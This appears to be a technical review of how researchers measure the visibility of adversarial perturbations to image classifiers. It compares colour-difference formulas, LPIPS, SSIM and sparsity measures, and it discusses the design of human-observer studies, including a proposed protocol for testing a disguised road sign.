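The S terms adjust for the eye's uneven sensitivity. For example, people notice a small difference in vividness more easily between two greyish colours than between two bright ones. $R_T$ is a correction that mainly affects blues, and the k terms are normally 1. A colour difference of about 1 is close to the smallest that people can see between two flat samples side by side.

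The estimated colour difference does not always increase with the L1 norm. For a mid-grey pixel on the standard colour scale for screens, raising only the green value by 0.1 gives a difference of about 17, and raising only the blue value by 0.1 gives about 12. Raising all three values by 0.1 triples the L1 norm but gives a difference of only about 9, because the pixel becomes a lighter grey without taking on a tint.

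However, the formula describes large, flat samples, and adversarial perturbations are often fine speckle. The eye resolves fine detail less sharply in colour than in brightness. In the panda experiment, people needed a larger change to notice scattered pixels when only red changed than when all three colours did, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the grey pixel.

CIEDE2000 gives one number per pixel, so a researcher has to choose how to combine the numbers across an image. How they are combined can matter more than which formula is used. The table assumes that the two equal-L1 images started as a plain dark grey, with every value at 0.2.

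| Score | Every value raised by 0.0123 | 21 pixels raised by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 37.8 | 37.8 |
| PSNR, whole image | 38 dB | 21 dB |
| PSNR, altered pixels only | 38 dB | 4 dB |
| CIEDE2000, average over pixels | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| CIEDE2000, largest value | 1.0 | 60 |

The two images have almost the same average change by this measure. One has a faint change that a viewer might just detect in a side-by-side comparison, and the other has a pale mark on a dark background.

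### Weighting by texture

Another approach keeps the absolute pixel change but counts it for less where the original is busy. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, studied patches designed to be invisible and used this distance for a patch of w by h pixels:

$$D=\frac{1}{wh}\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-\hat x_k|}{\sigma_k+\lambda},\qquad \sigma_k=\sqrt{\min\left(\sigma_k^{\text{row}},\,\sigma_k^{\text{column}}\right)}$$

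The sum runs over the pixels in the patch. The two standard deviations measure how much the original varies among a pixel and its neighbours, one along the row and the other along the column. The small constant λ prevents division by zero. Without the denominator, D would be the average absolute change inside the patch.

If the smaller standard deviation is 0.16 in a patch of gravel and 0.01 on a wall, σ is 0.4 for the gravel and 0.1 for the wall, so a change on the wall counts about four times as much as the same change on the gravel. Using the smaller of the two standard deviations also protects clean edges. Values along a vertical edge vary sharply across the row but hardly at all down the column, so the formula treats the edge as smooth and counts noise there heavily.

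This distance shares the L1 norm's weakness with concentrated changes. It grows in direct proportion to each change, so a few large changes can give the same total as many small ones. It also would not help with Custom Sign, the attack on blank discs. A blank disc has no texture, so the formula gives every pixel the same weight and ranks perturbations exactly as the average absolute change does.

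Weighting by texture can also underestimate how visible opaque patches are. The weights come from the original picture, so a plain white sticker on gravel gets a lower visibility score because of the gravel's texture, even though the sticker covers that texture.

Karli, Sen and Temizel (2022), in *Improving Perceptual Quality of Adversarial Images Using Perceptual Distance Minimization*, used a similar texture map to move perturbations into busy areas. They then adjusted the attack's strength until it fooled the classifier as often as before. For an iterative attack that fooled Inception v3 on 90% of a set of ImageNet photographs, the average L2 norm rose by 19%, but the average LPIPS distance, a network-based measure of visibility, fell by 40%. The weighting therefore made the perturbations more visible as measured by L2 but less visible as measured by LPIPS. Existing knowledge of contrast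 masking suggests that LPIPS is the better guide here, but Karli and colleagues did not ask observers to judge the images.

When Dutta and Zhang raised the weight of their attack's penalty on D from 0 to 10, the result barely changed. SSIM inside the patch rose from 0.943 to 0.945, and LPIPS fell from 0.111 to 0.108. They attribute most of their patches' invisibility to another part of the method, which preserves each pixel's base colour and makes larger changes where there is more texture.

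### LPIPS

LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, compares how an image-recognition network responds to the two pictures. Such a network processes an image in layers. At each position in a layer it produces a list of responses, one for each pattern that the layer can detect, such as an edge or a texture. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use a version that can be written as

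$$d(x,\hat x)=\sqrt{\sum_{l}\frac{1}{w_lh_l}\sum_{i,j}\left\|\hat g_l(x)_{ij}-\hat g_l(\hat x)_{ij}\right\|_2^2}$$

The calculation goes through these steps:

- Run both images through the network and record the responses at every position (i, j) of every layer l.
- Scale each list of responses to a length of 1, which gives ĝ.
- Take the squared distance between the two images' lists at each position, and average over the $w_l \times h_l$ positions in the layer.
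- Add up the layers and take the square root.

The original LPIPS also gives each type of response a weight, fitted to people's judgments of which images look more alike. Laidlaw and colleagues leave out the weights because the measure's creators found that it works well without them.

A norm treats the pixels as an unordered list, whereas LPIPS responds to patterns in neighbouring pixels, from fine edges in its network's early layers to larger shapes in the later ones. A small shift in a photograph's position changes almost every pixel value, but the network still detects much the same patterns, so LPIPS should rise less than one would expect from the norms.

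A small patch affects few positions, so averaging over all positions dilutes its effect. Scaling the response vector at each position to length 1 also limits how much that position can contribute, since two such vectors can be at most 2 apart. Once a patch has completely changed the responses at its position, making it more garish adds little to the distance.

The measures can also miss isolated specks. Tran and colleagues compared attacks on CIFAR-10 with an L1 limit of 12 and an L∞ limit of 0.03. The table includes AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks.

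| Attack | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, L1 limit | 31.6 dB | 0.963 | 0.0073 |
| Projected gradient descent, L∞ limit | 31.2 dB | 0.958 | 0.0071 |
| AutoAttack, L1 limit | 31.0 dB | 0.958 | 0.0117 |
| AutoAttack, L∞ limit | 30.8 dB | 0.954 | 0.0079 |

In the researchers' own judgement, the L1 attacks are very visible, with strangely coloured pixels scattered across the picture. Yet by PSNR and SSIM, those images are slightly closer to the originals than the L∞ ones. By LPIPS, the L1 version of AutoAttack is clearly the worst, but the two versions of projected gradient descent score nearly the same. The researchers also found sparse changes much harder to see in the larger ImageNet photographs, so the disagreement between the formulas and their judgement may be specific to tiny pictures.

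### How an average hides a patch

Dutta and Zhang scored patches over the whole image and over the altered region alone. Each patch was 84 by 84 pixels and covered 14% of an ImageNet photograph. The table gives their results for attacks on one network, Swin Transformer Base. GDPA blends a patch partly into the photograph, and masked projected gradient descent limits each change inside the patch to 16/255.

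| Patch | SSIM inside | SSIM whole image | LPIPS inside | LPIPS whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues' printed pattern | 0.003 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| LaVAN | 0.004 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| GDPA | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Masked projected gradient descent | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| IAP | 0.97 | 0.994 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Brown and colleagues' pattern has almost nothing in common with the picture beneath it, yet the whole image still has an SSIM of 0.83 because the score is an average. If SSIM falls from 1 to 0 throughout the 14% of the image that the patch covers, the average drops by 0.14. Windows that straddle the patch's border presumably account for the remaining 0.03, and no other pattern of that size could lower the average much further.

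The same attack at different patch sizes gives even clearer evidence:

| Share of image covered | SSIM inside | SSIM whole image | LPIPS inside | LPIPS whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.640 | 0.992 | 0.413 | 0.014 |
| 4% | 0.784 | 0.991 | 0.308 | 0.014 |
| 8% | 0.896 | 0.991 | 0.183 | 0.012 |
| 14% | 0.970 | 0.994 | 0.070 | 0.010 |

A smaller patch has to alter its pixels more to fool the network, as the scores inside the patch show. Over the whole image, the smaller area offsets the stronger change, so SSIM stays between 0.991 and 0.994. A reader who saw only the whole-image column would conclude that the four patches are equally hard to see.

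In Dutta and Zhang's test with observers, participants picked out 94.5% of the images altered by masked projected gradient descent and 4.2% of those altered by IAP. Across all the networks and datasets in the study, the average whole-image SSIM was between 0.94 and 0.96 for masked projected gradient descent and between 0.97 and 0.996 for IAP. An average SSIM of about 0.95 can therefore accompany patches that observers nearly always spot. The test covered only two attacks, so the results can't show where between them a visibility threshold might lie.

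A researcher who knows the mask can easily score the altered region separately. For a perturbation without a mask, the researcher can report the worst score of any window. A maximum over single pixels would be too strict, because one bright speck would be enough to give an image a bad score. In the panda experiment, participants often gave up without finding a single altered value. A sensible window is therefore large enough for a person to make out at the expected viewing distance.

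Like the average change inside a mask, a local score leaves out the patch's size, so it needs the area beside it.

Different measures can also give conflicting results for the same region. Dutta and Zhang also used CLIPScore, which compares images using the internal responses of CLIP, an image-and-text model. For attacks on the VGG16 network, the inside of IAP's patches was closer to the original than the inside of masked projected gradient descent's patches when measured by SSIM and LPIPS, but slightly further away when measured by CLIPScore (72.7 against 73.9). For whole images, IAP's results were closer to the original by CLIPScore too.

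### A correlation of 0.94

The best evidence for LPIPS comes from a test in which Laidlaw and colleagues showed online workers pairs of photographs and asked whether they were the same or different. The pairs came from seven attacks, each at three strengths. Five were existing attacks that limited the L2 or L∞ norm, distorted shapes, shifted colours or altered the image through its JPEG compression. The other two limited LPIPS itself.

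The researchers compared the average LPIPS distance for each of the 21 combinations with the share of pairs that workers called different. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet and nearly as high when it used ResNet-50. Even an untrained network with random weights gave a better correlation than the L2 norm, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from comparing local patterns and doesn't depend on training.

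Sen and colleagues, by contrast, found that neither SSIM nor network-based distances match just-noticeable differences. These findings are compatible because the two groups judged measures by different criteria. Sen and colleagues wanted a measure to have about the same value whenever a person first noticed a change in an individual image, while a correlation only requires the measure to rise fairly steadily with detection.

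The 0.94 also describes averages over many photographs. If an attack is obvious on a clear sky but invisible on a forest, a measure that misses this difference can still give the right average for the attack. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the visibility threshold may depend on the image.

Even for averages, a correlation of 0.94 means that a straight-line prediction is typically off by about a third of the standard deviation in detection rates. If that standard deviation were 25 percentage points, the typical error would be 8 or 9 points. The researchers chose AlexNet because it did best on these data, which may inflate the correlation slightly, although the creators of LPIPS had already found that AlexNet worked best.

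The results also depend on the kinds of change tested. Sen and colleagues included boxes, scattered pixels and single values. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test patches, which they class as changes that people may notice. Their result therefore supports using LPIPS to compare the average visibility of attacks that alter a whole picture in different ways, but not setting a universal LPIPS threshold or using a whole-image score for a sticker. L2 and L∞ are poor measures for comparing whole-picture attacks, since they gave widely different distances to attacks that people found about equally visible.

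### Sparsity and smoothness

Eilers, Duhme and Jiang took a different approach and measured the shape of the perturbation itself. One of their two measures of sparsity, the Hoyer measure, uses the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm:

$$S=\frac{\sqrt{n}-\|r\|_1/\|r\|_2}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

The first measure is 0 when every value changes by the same amount and 1 when only one value changes. Of the two images whose perturbations have the same L1 norm, the evenly changed one scores 0 and the one with 21 changed pixels scores 0.87. The other measure is the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth. Here, the total change corresponds to total wealth, and each pixel value corresponds to a person.

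These measures don't depend on where the altered values are, so they can't separate a solid block from scattered dots. The smoothness measures can. Two of them blur the perturbation r at increasing strengths α and record how much it changes:

$$T(r)=-\int_{0}^{\infty}e^{-\alpha}\,\left|B_\alpha(r)-r\right|\,d\alpha$$

$B_\alpha$ is either a Gaussian blur or a filter that removes fine detail. A smooth perturbation scores close to 0 because blurring hardly changes it, while a rough one gets a large negative score. The factor $e^{-\alpha}$ stops the heaviest blurs from dominating. The third measure estimates each value from its neighbours and the local slope, then takes the L2 norm of the errors.

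To compare norms fairly, the researchers made every attack strong enough to cut the model's accuracy to a third of its normal level. Smoothness generally rose with p, the exponent of the norm that limited the attack, and levelled off at about 1.4. Sparsity peaked near 1.3 rather than at 1, the value usually associated with sparse changes. They attribute part of this to using a different search algorithm at exactly p = 1.

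The panda experiment is some evidence that smoothness affects visibility, because people noticed grainy noise at less than half the strength of a smooth shift in contrast. But the box in the middle of the picture also stood out, even though the change was smooth everywhere except at the box's edges.

Smoothness scores also depend on a perturbation's strength as well as its pattern, since halving every change halves the score. They ignore the photograph, so noise that follows the texture of gravel gets the same score on a clear sky. They are useful for describing what an attack does, but without tests on observers we can only guess how well they measure visibility.

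### Scores that need no original

PSNR, SSIM, CIEDE2000, texture weighting and LPIPS all compare an altered image with its original, so they are candidates for measuring perceptibility. As measures of conspicuousness, they have the same problem the L1 norm has with Custom Sign, because viewers never see the original. If an attacker replaces a patch of grass with a natural picture of other grass, SSIM inside the patch will be low because the blades don't line up, but a viewer would notice nothing odd.

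Total variation needs only the altered image. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, give it as

$$TV(\hat x)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(\hat x_{i,j}-\hat x_{i+1,j})^2+(\hat x_{i,j}-\hat x_{i,j+1})^2}$$

Total variation adds up the differences between each pixel and its neighbours below and to the right. Attackers use it as a penalty because a camera may not pick up fine noise on a printed pattern.

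Total variation would be a misleading measure of visibility. If 100 pixels in an image of a plain grey wall are changed by 0.5, total variation is about 20 when they form a solid 10 by 10 square and about 171 when they are scattered so that none touch. The L1 norm is 50 in both cases, so total variation does detect a difference that norms miss. But the solid square is still visible despite its lower score, and an untouched photograph of gravel could score higher than either. Nguyen and colleagues also describe a non-printability score, which adds up each pixel's distance from the nearest colour that a printer can produce. Like total variation, it needs no original image, but it measures how printable the colours are, not what people notice.

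General-purpose image-quality scores such as BRISQUE and NIQE also work without an original image to compare against. They measure how closely a picture's statistics resemble those of ordinary photographs. They are suited to detecting blur and compression, but a natural-looking sticker in an absurd place could easily score well.

Programs that search for adversarial patches are another possible substitute, since they also receive only the altered image. Dutta and Zhang ran several attacks against six of these defences. Masked projected gradient descent still fooled the classifier more than 92% of the time against three of them, although people had picked out 94.5% of that attack's images. A fourth defence cut the attack's success to 11.6%. So a patch that gets past a defence may still be obvious to a person, and the defences differ too much for any one of them to measure how conspicuous a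 patch is.

### Optimising against the formula

An attacker can search for perturbations that score well on any fixed formula, including the more elaborate ones. EAD's perturbations on ImageNet, for example, had low L1 norms but made large changes to single pixels.

Karli and colleagues adjusted finished adversarial examples to lower either LPIPS or the L2 norm while keeping them misclassified. The table shows the effect on images made with the fast gradient sign method, which fooled Inception v3 in 60% of cases.

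| Images | LPIPS × 100 | L2, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 1.10 | 0.94 |
| Adjusted to lower LPIPS | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Adjusted to lower L2 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

When the search lowered LPIPS directly, LPIPS fell by 76% but the L2 norm fell by only 7%. The search may have moved the perturbation to where people can't see it, or it may have found changes that people would still notice but that the network behind LPIPS is insensitive to. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Showing people the images from the last two rows would be a good test, because those rows have similar LPIPS distances but very different L2 norms.

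LPIPS is vulnerable because it relies on a neural network's internal responses. Small changes can have large, unexpected effects on such responses, which is why adversarial perturbations exist. The risk is greatest when the network under attack also calculates the distance, which Laidlaw and colleagues call a self-bounded attack. They also test attacks that use a separate AlexNet to calculate the distance.

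The results are fairly encouraging for LPIPS. Six of the 21 points used to calculate the correlation of 0.94 came from attacks that search within an LPIPS limit, so LPIPS still tracked human judgments at least roughly when attacks were optimised against it. These attacks were the strongest at a given rate of human detection. In a separate test on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, the stronger of the two reduced the accuracy of the most robust classifier to 2.4%. An attacker can therefore gain a good deal by optimising against LPIPS even if it remains roughly accurate.

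Scoring the images with a formula that the attack did not use gives some protection, provided that the two formulas are really different. For example, PSNR does not provide an independent check on an attack that minimises the L2 norm, because lowering the L2 norm always raises PSNR.

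## Testing visibility with human observers

The surest way to find out whether a formula fails to capture visible changes is to show the images to people, as Sitawarin and colleagues encouraged others to do. But an observer test can easily measure something other than what the researcher intended. Someone who can't tell which of two photographs is fake after viewing them for three seconds might spot the change at once by switching between the altered photograph and its original.

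### Matching the test to the question

| Question | Test | What the test can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Can people tell the altered image from the original? | Show both and ask for a forced choice, or ask "same or different?" | Whether anyone would notice without the original |
| How strong must the change be before people see it? | Raise and lower its strength to find the just-noticeable difference | Whether a visible change looks suspicious |
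| Does the altered image look odd by itself? | Show single images, some of them unaltered | Whether people could find the change by comparing |
| Do people still read the content correctly? | Ask for a label | Whether they noticed a change |
| Do people suspect tampering? | Ask for a free description, then a rating | What they would do about it |

In a forced choice, participants see two images and must pick one, such as the one that looks altered. Guessing is right 50% of the time, regardless of how reluctant participants are to say they saw something. That reluctance does affect answers to "same or different?", so researchers include pairs of identical images. Laidlaw and colleagues showed each image for one second, with a quarter-second blank in between. Without the blank, participants could notice the change as a flicker. Their workers called 4.1% of identical pairs different.

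To measure a just-noticeable difference, the researcher raises the strength of a change until the participant sees it, lowers it until it disappears, and repeats. People tend to stick with their last answer, so the measured threshold is too high when the strength is rising and too low when it is falling. Averaging the two cancels much of this error. Sen and colleagues used a version in which participants controlled the strength themselves. The method only works for changes whose strength can be varied gradually. For example, painting only half the lettering on a sign doesn't produce a fainter version of the same change, and the result may no longer fool the classifier.

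Asking people to label an image can miss subtle effects. Google DeepMind (2024) describes experiments that instead asked people questions such as which image was more "sheep-like". People picked the image altered towards that label more than half the time, even though they still saw the original content clearly and would have shown no effect in a labelling test.

Ranking is useful for comparing attacks. Salamati and colleagues chose it because people are better at stating preferences than at rating similarity with numbers. About ten rounds of questions were enough to find an image that fooled the classifier. But a ranking only compares images with each other, so the best of 20 images can still be obviously altered.

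When a study tests for suspicion, participants have to describe what they see in their own words before they rate it, because a scale from "ordinary" to "suspicious" suggests to them that there may be something to suspect.

### A forced choice between real and altered photographs

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) tested two attacks that put no limit on any norm. The colour attack has a neural network recolour a greyscale version of a photograph, and searches for colours that make a classifier choose a target label. To keep the result natural, it gives the network samples of the original colours from areas where the colour is least uncertain, such as a grey road. The texture attack adds texture from a photograph of the target class.

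Online workers saw an altered and an unaltered photograph for three seconds and picked the one that looked real. At least 10 workers judged each of the 600 pairs per attack, and 598 workers took part in total. If workers recognise the altered photograph in a share d of trials and guess in the rest, they choose it as real in (1 − d)/2 of all trials. The last column of the table lists the estimates of d from this formula.

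| Attack | Average L∞ norm, 0–1 scale | Altered photograph chosen as real | Estimated share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.054 | 50.6% | 0% |
| Iterative fast gradient method | 0.051 | 49.7% | 1% |
| The same method, stronger | 0.21 | 35.5% | 29% |
| The same method, strongest | 0.347 | 33.2% | 34% |
| Colour attack, most natural version | 0.425 | 47.6% | 5% |
| Colour attack, fewer original colours | 0.489 | 43.7% | 13% |
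| Texture attack, most natural version | 0.198 | 43.3% | 13% |
| Texture attack, least natural version | 0.315 | 40.6% | 19% |

The colour attack's largest changes were twice as large as those of the stronger gradient attack, yet workers judged its photographs to be real much more often. This is good evidence that L∞ can't be used to rank different kinds of attack by how real their images look. Bhattad and colleagues don't report L1 norms.

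Their text gives 47.6% and 43.3% as the averages for the two attacks, but the tables show that these are the scores for the best version of each. The worst colour version scored 42.7%. It was also harder to defend against, since it still fooled the network 52% of the time after JPEG compression, compared with 38% for the version that scored 47.6%. No single version had both the best visibility score and the best robustness score.

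With 600 pairs and 10 judgements of each, the standard error of a score near 50% is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{600\times 10}}\approx 0.0065$$

or about 0.65 percentage points. The score of 47.6% is 2.4 points below chance, which is 3.7 standard errors. The score of 43.3% is more than ten standard errors below. If the judgements are independent, workers could therefore tell even the most natural colour changes from real photographs slightly better than by guessing.

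The judgements are not fully independent. A worker could complete up to five rounds, and the 600 pairs for each attack came from only 200 altered photographs. Answers that share a worker or a photograph tend to agree, so the 6,000 judgements carry less information than 6,000 independent ones would. The 47.6% result would be compatible with chance at the usual 95% level if the standard error were about 1.9 times as large, which is what about 1,700 independent judgements would give.

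Workers also had strong preferences about subjects. In one colour version, which scored 47.3% overall, they chose altered mergansers (a kind of duck) as real 65% of the time and altered photocopiers only 30%. Carlini and Wagner's much fainter changes produced a similar split, 68% and 39%. A preference for ducks wouldn't affect a choice between two versions of the same duck photograph, so the pairs probably showed different photographs. In that case the test measured how real an altered photograph looks, not whether people could tell it from its own original. Choosing by subject also pulls the overall score towards 50%, because the choice depends less on the alteration.

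Comparing the attacks subject by subject removes most of this effect. The same colour version scored below Carlini and Wagner's attack for eight of the ten subjects, by 3.2 points on average. The standard error across subjects is about 1.3 points, so the difference remains, but the evidence for it is weaker than one would expect from 6,000 judgements.

The test may also be insensitive to faint noise. The weakest gradient attack scored 49.7% even though its typical change was about 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. (This assumes that the paper's L2 figures are root-mean-square changes per value. They must be averaged somehow, because they are smaller than the L∞ norms, and an ordinary L2 norm can't be.) Sen and colleagues' participants noticed similar noise at 4 steps in a photograph of a panda when they could compare it with the original. The two studies used different photographs and different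 tasks, and the difference in task could easily account for a gap of this size.

### "Hard to distinguish" and "indistinguishable"

Bhattad and colleagues write that workers had a hard time distinguishing the images, and elsewhere that the changes are imperceptible because the scores are close to 50%. The data support only the first claim. If the changes were imperceptible, workers would do no better than guessing, which would give a score of about 50%. For the best colour version, the 95% confidence interval is 46.3% to 48.9% if judgements are independent, which is close to 50% but excludes it and suggests that workers did slightly better than guessing.

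The average can also hide photographs that are obviously altered. An estimated recognition rate of 5% could mean that viewers spotted every image one time in twenty. It could also mean that everyone spotted 10 of the 200 altered photographs and nobody spotted the other 190. An attacker who can choose which image to use would prefer the second case. Scores for each photograph would distinguish the two cases, although with ten judgements per pair those scores would be rough.

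A small study that finds no difference between two images isn't enough to call them indistinguishable. If 40 judgements split exactly evenly, the confidence interval still runs from about 35% to 65%, which is compatible with people recognising the altered image in nearly a third of trials and guessing in the rest.

A better approach is to decide in advance how large a difference from chance would matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval falls within that margin. With a margin of 5 points either side of 50%, the colour attack (47.6%) would count as practically indistinguishable, but the texture attack (43.3%) would not. The colour attack's score differs reliably from 50%, but by too little to matter under this margin.

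Bhattad and colleagues say the fall from 47.6% to 43.7% for a stronger version of the colour attack is not significant, but it would be more than four standard errors if the judgements were independent. They may mean that it is small compared with the fall for the gradient attack, which is true.

### Judging one image at a time

In a test of conspicuousness, participants must not see the original for comparison. For the master's thesis *Exploiting Human Perception for Adversarial Attacks*, Quan (2020) showed 165 online workers single images and asked whether an adversary had altered each one to fool an AI system. The 820 images were 20 original photographs and 800 altered versions of them, saved at successive stages of four attacks. Five workers judged each image, and the share of originals that workers called altered served as the baseline.

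The attacks paired two search methods with different norms. GenAttack, a genetic search, did clearly better than Boundary Attack on L2 distance, but workers rated the two about equally. Quan reports that after 50,000 steps, people could hardly tell Boundary Attack's images from untouched photographs. In one example, GenAttack's squared L2 distance was about a third of Boundary Attack's for the same photograph, but GenAttack left a visible discolouration on a squirrel's neck.

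Each plotted percentage seems to come from about 100 judgements, five for each of 20 images, and so does the baseline. With samples of this size, two percentages near 50% must differ by about 14 points for the difference to be reliable. The result described as "could hardly tell" is therefore compatible with a fairly large real difference.

The test also included very few unaltered images, on average fewer than one among the 24 or 25 that each worker saw. A worker who always answered "altered" would have been right about 98% of the time, and workers who expected an even mix may have called some visibly altered images clean to balance their answers. Using equal numbers of altered and unaltered images would avoid this and give a much more reliable baseline.

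Measured visibility also depends on how researchers combine the observers' answers. If each of the eleven workers in Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues' face study had an independent 60% chance of spotting an alteration, the majority vote would catch it about 75% of the time. A majority vote therefore overstates what one guard would notice, though it suits a setting where several guards confer.

### One changed pixel

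A one-pixel attack counts as one of the least visible by L1 norm, since its norm can't exceed 3. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) found in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* that changing a single pixel was enough to fool networks on 68.36% of CIFAR-10 test images and 16.04% of ImageNet test images.

Researchers still commonly assume that people cannot see the changed pixel in a one-pixel attack. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies and describes the attack as misleading a classifier without a perceptible change. The measures it lists as best practice include PSNR, SSIM and perceptual similarity, but not tests with human observers. PSNR is a weak substitute for such tests because it does not depend on where the pixel is or how large the picture appears on the screen. Turning one white pixel black gives a PSNR of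 about 30 decibels in a 32 by 32 colour image and about 50 in a 299 by 299 one.

Display size probably matters more than anything in those formulas. Suppose both pictures are 10 cm wide on a screen 60 cm away, and one pixel on a white background is turned black, which gives an L1 norm of 3 in either picture. In the 32 by 32 picture, that pixel is a 3 mm square that spans about 18 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) and would be hard to miss. In the larger picture, it spans about 2 arcminutes, close to the finest detail that people with normal sight can resolve.

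OPA2D, a later one-pixel attack, reportedly reduced the share of participants who noticed the change from about 81% with an earlier attack to 49%. If those figures are right, the earlier attack was far from invisible. How visible the new one is depends on how often the same people would call an untouched image altered. Let h be the share of altered images that participants call altered and f the share of unaltered images that they call altered. If people who see nothing guess "altered" at the same rate f for both kinds, the share who really saw the change is

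$$d=\frac{h-f}{1-f}$$

| False alarms, f | Really seen when h = 81% | Really seen when h = 49% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 46% |
| 20% | 76% | 36% |
| 40% | 68% | 15% |

The earlier attack is easy to see at any of these rates. For the new attack, 49% could mean that nearly half the participants saw the pixel or that fewer than one in six did.

A less visible attack may need a higher L1 norm. *Attacking convolutional neural network using differential evolution* describes an attack that may change several pixels but limits how strongly it distorts each one. The paper predicts that each change will be less perceptible than in the one-pixel attack, and it reports that few or none of the changed pixels are noticeable in its example pictures. Five pixels that change by 0.3 in each colour channel have a total norm of 4.5, which is higher than any one-pixel attack can reach. Observers could test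 whether five faint dots are harder to see than one strong one.

### Viewing conditions

The conditions of a test can change its result as much as the attack does. People are more likely to find a small change when they have more time, and a car's speed determines how long its occupants can look at a road sign. The 25-metre approach in Sitawarin and colleagues' drive-by test takes 5.6 seconds at 16 km/h but 1.8 seconds at 50 km/h.

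Viewing distance and the sign's size on the screen together determine the angle it fills in the viewer's eye. A 30-inch sign seen from 25 metres spans about 1.7 degrees. To match that on a screen 60 cm away, the sign should be only 1.8 cm wide. Showing it 10 cm wide tests what people notice from about 4.6 metres, which is a fair distance for a pedestrian at the kerb but not for a driver.

Online workers use screens of different sizes, so fixing a picture's width in pixels doesn't fix the visual angle it covers. To work out the size of the pixels, researchers often ask participants to hold a bank card against the screen and adjust a rectangle to match it, but they still have to trust participants to sit at the right distance.

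Forewarning is harder to control because it can't be undone. Quan's workers knew that some images were altered to fool an AI system, so they were looking for signs of tampering. Bhattad and colleagues' workers knew that one photograph in each pair was fake. Drivers have no such warning. Even if a researcher says nothing beforehand, once they ask about tampering, the participant is forewarned for every later image. A study of unprompted noticing can therefore count only one critical image per person, so it needs many more people.

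Catch trials use either unaltered images, which measure false alarms, or obvious alterations, which show whether participants are paying attention. Excluding people who miss the obvious alterations makes the data cleaner, but the remaining group is more attentive than the public. Researchers who want to know what passers-by would notice should report the results with and without those exclusions.

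### A protocol for a repainted sign

Custom Sign's painted discs work as a disguise only if people mistake them for something ordinary, such as graffiti, so real graffiti is the natural control. Without such a control, a test like Dutta and Zhang's can show which of two patches is easier to spot, but not whether either would pass as ordinary.

A test could use three groups:

- One group sees attacked signs. The researcher draws 50 at random from those that fool the classifier under simulated road conditions, since picking the neatest ones would flatter the attack.
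- A control group sees 50 discs of the same colours with ordinary graffiti on them, painted without any attack and covering about the same area.
- A smaller group sees clean traffic signs, to measure how often people find something odd about a sign that nobody has touched.

Each participant watches one video, filmed from the driver's seat, that approaches a single sign over 50 metres at 50 km/h. That takes 3.6 seconds. The instructions say only to watch as if driving and to expect questions about the street. The questions then follow in a fixed order, without a way back:

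1. What did you notice about the street?
2. What was on the round sign, and how do you think it got there?
3. How unusual was the sign, from 1 to 7, and would you report it?
4. Here are two painted signs. Someone designed one of them to fool a car's camera. Which one?

The main result is the share of participants who describe the sign as suspicious when answering the first two questions. Two people classify the answers using written rules fixed beforehand, without knowing which sign each participant saw. This figure excludes the later questions because they reveal too much.

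The claim to test is that an attacked sign raises suspicion at most slightly more often than graffiti does. Suppose the researcher sets the margin δ at 10 percentage points and expects a share p of 20% to be suspicious in both groups. The number needed in each group is

$$n=\frac{2p(1-p)(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{2\times 0.2\times 0.8\times 7.84}{0.01}\approx 251$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of confirming the claim if the groups really don't differ. About six people would judge each sign, and a correlation of 0.02 between their answers raises the number needed to about 276 per group. If 15% of responses are unusable, 350 people per group, or seven per sign, would be enough. With 100 more for the clean signs, the study needs 800 people.

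Choosing the margin deserves more thought than the sample-size calculation. A margin of 10 percentage points allows one extra suspicious viewer in ten. On a road with 1,000 drivers a day, that is 100 more people who could report the sign. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples the number of participants needed.

Suppose 300 people in each group give usable answers, and 72 are suspicious of the attacked signs and 60 of the graffiti. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 11. It isn't statistically significant, but the interval extends beyond the 10-point margin, so the study doesn't support the claim that the attack passes for graffiti. The report should include these figures, along with the viewing angle and time, the exact instructions, the painted area, and how often the same signs fooled the classifier.

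Question 4 tests whether people who have been warned about attacks can tell an attacked sign from one with ordinary graffiti. If participants choose correctly 80% of the time, road inspectors could probably learn to spot attacked signs, even if drivers overlook them.
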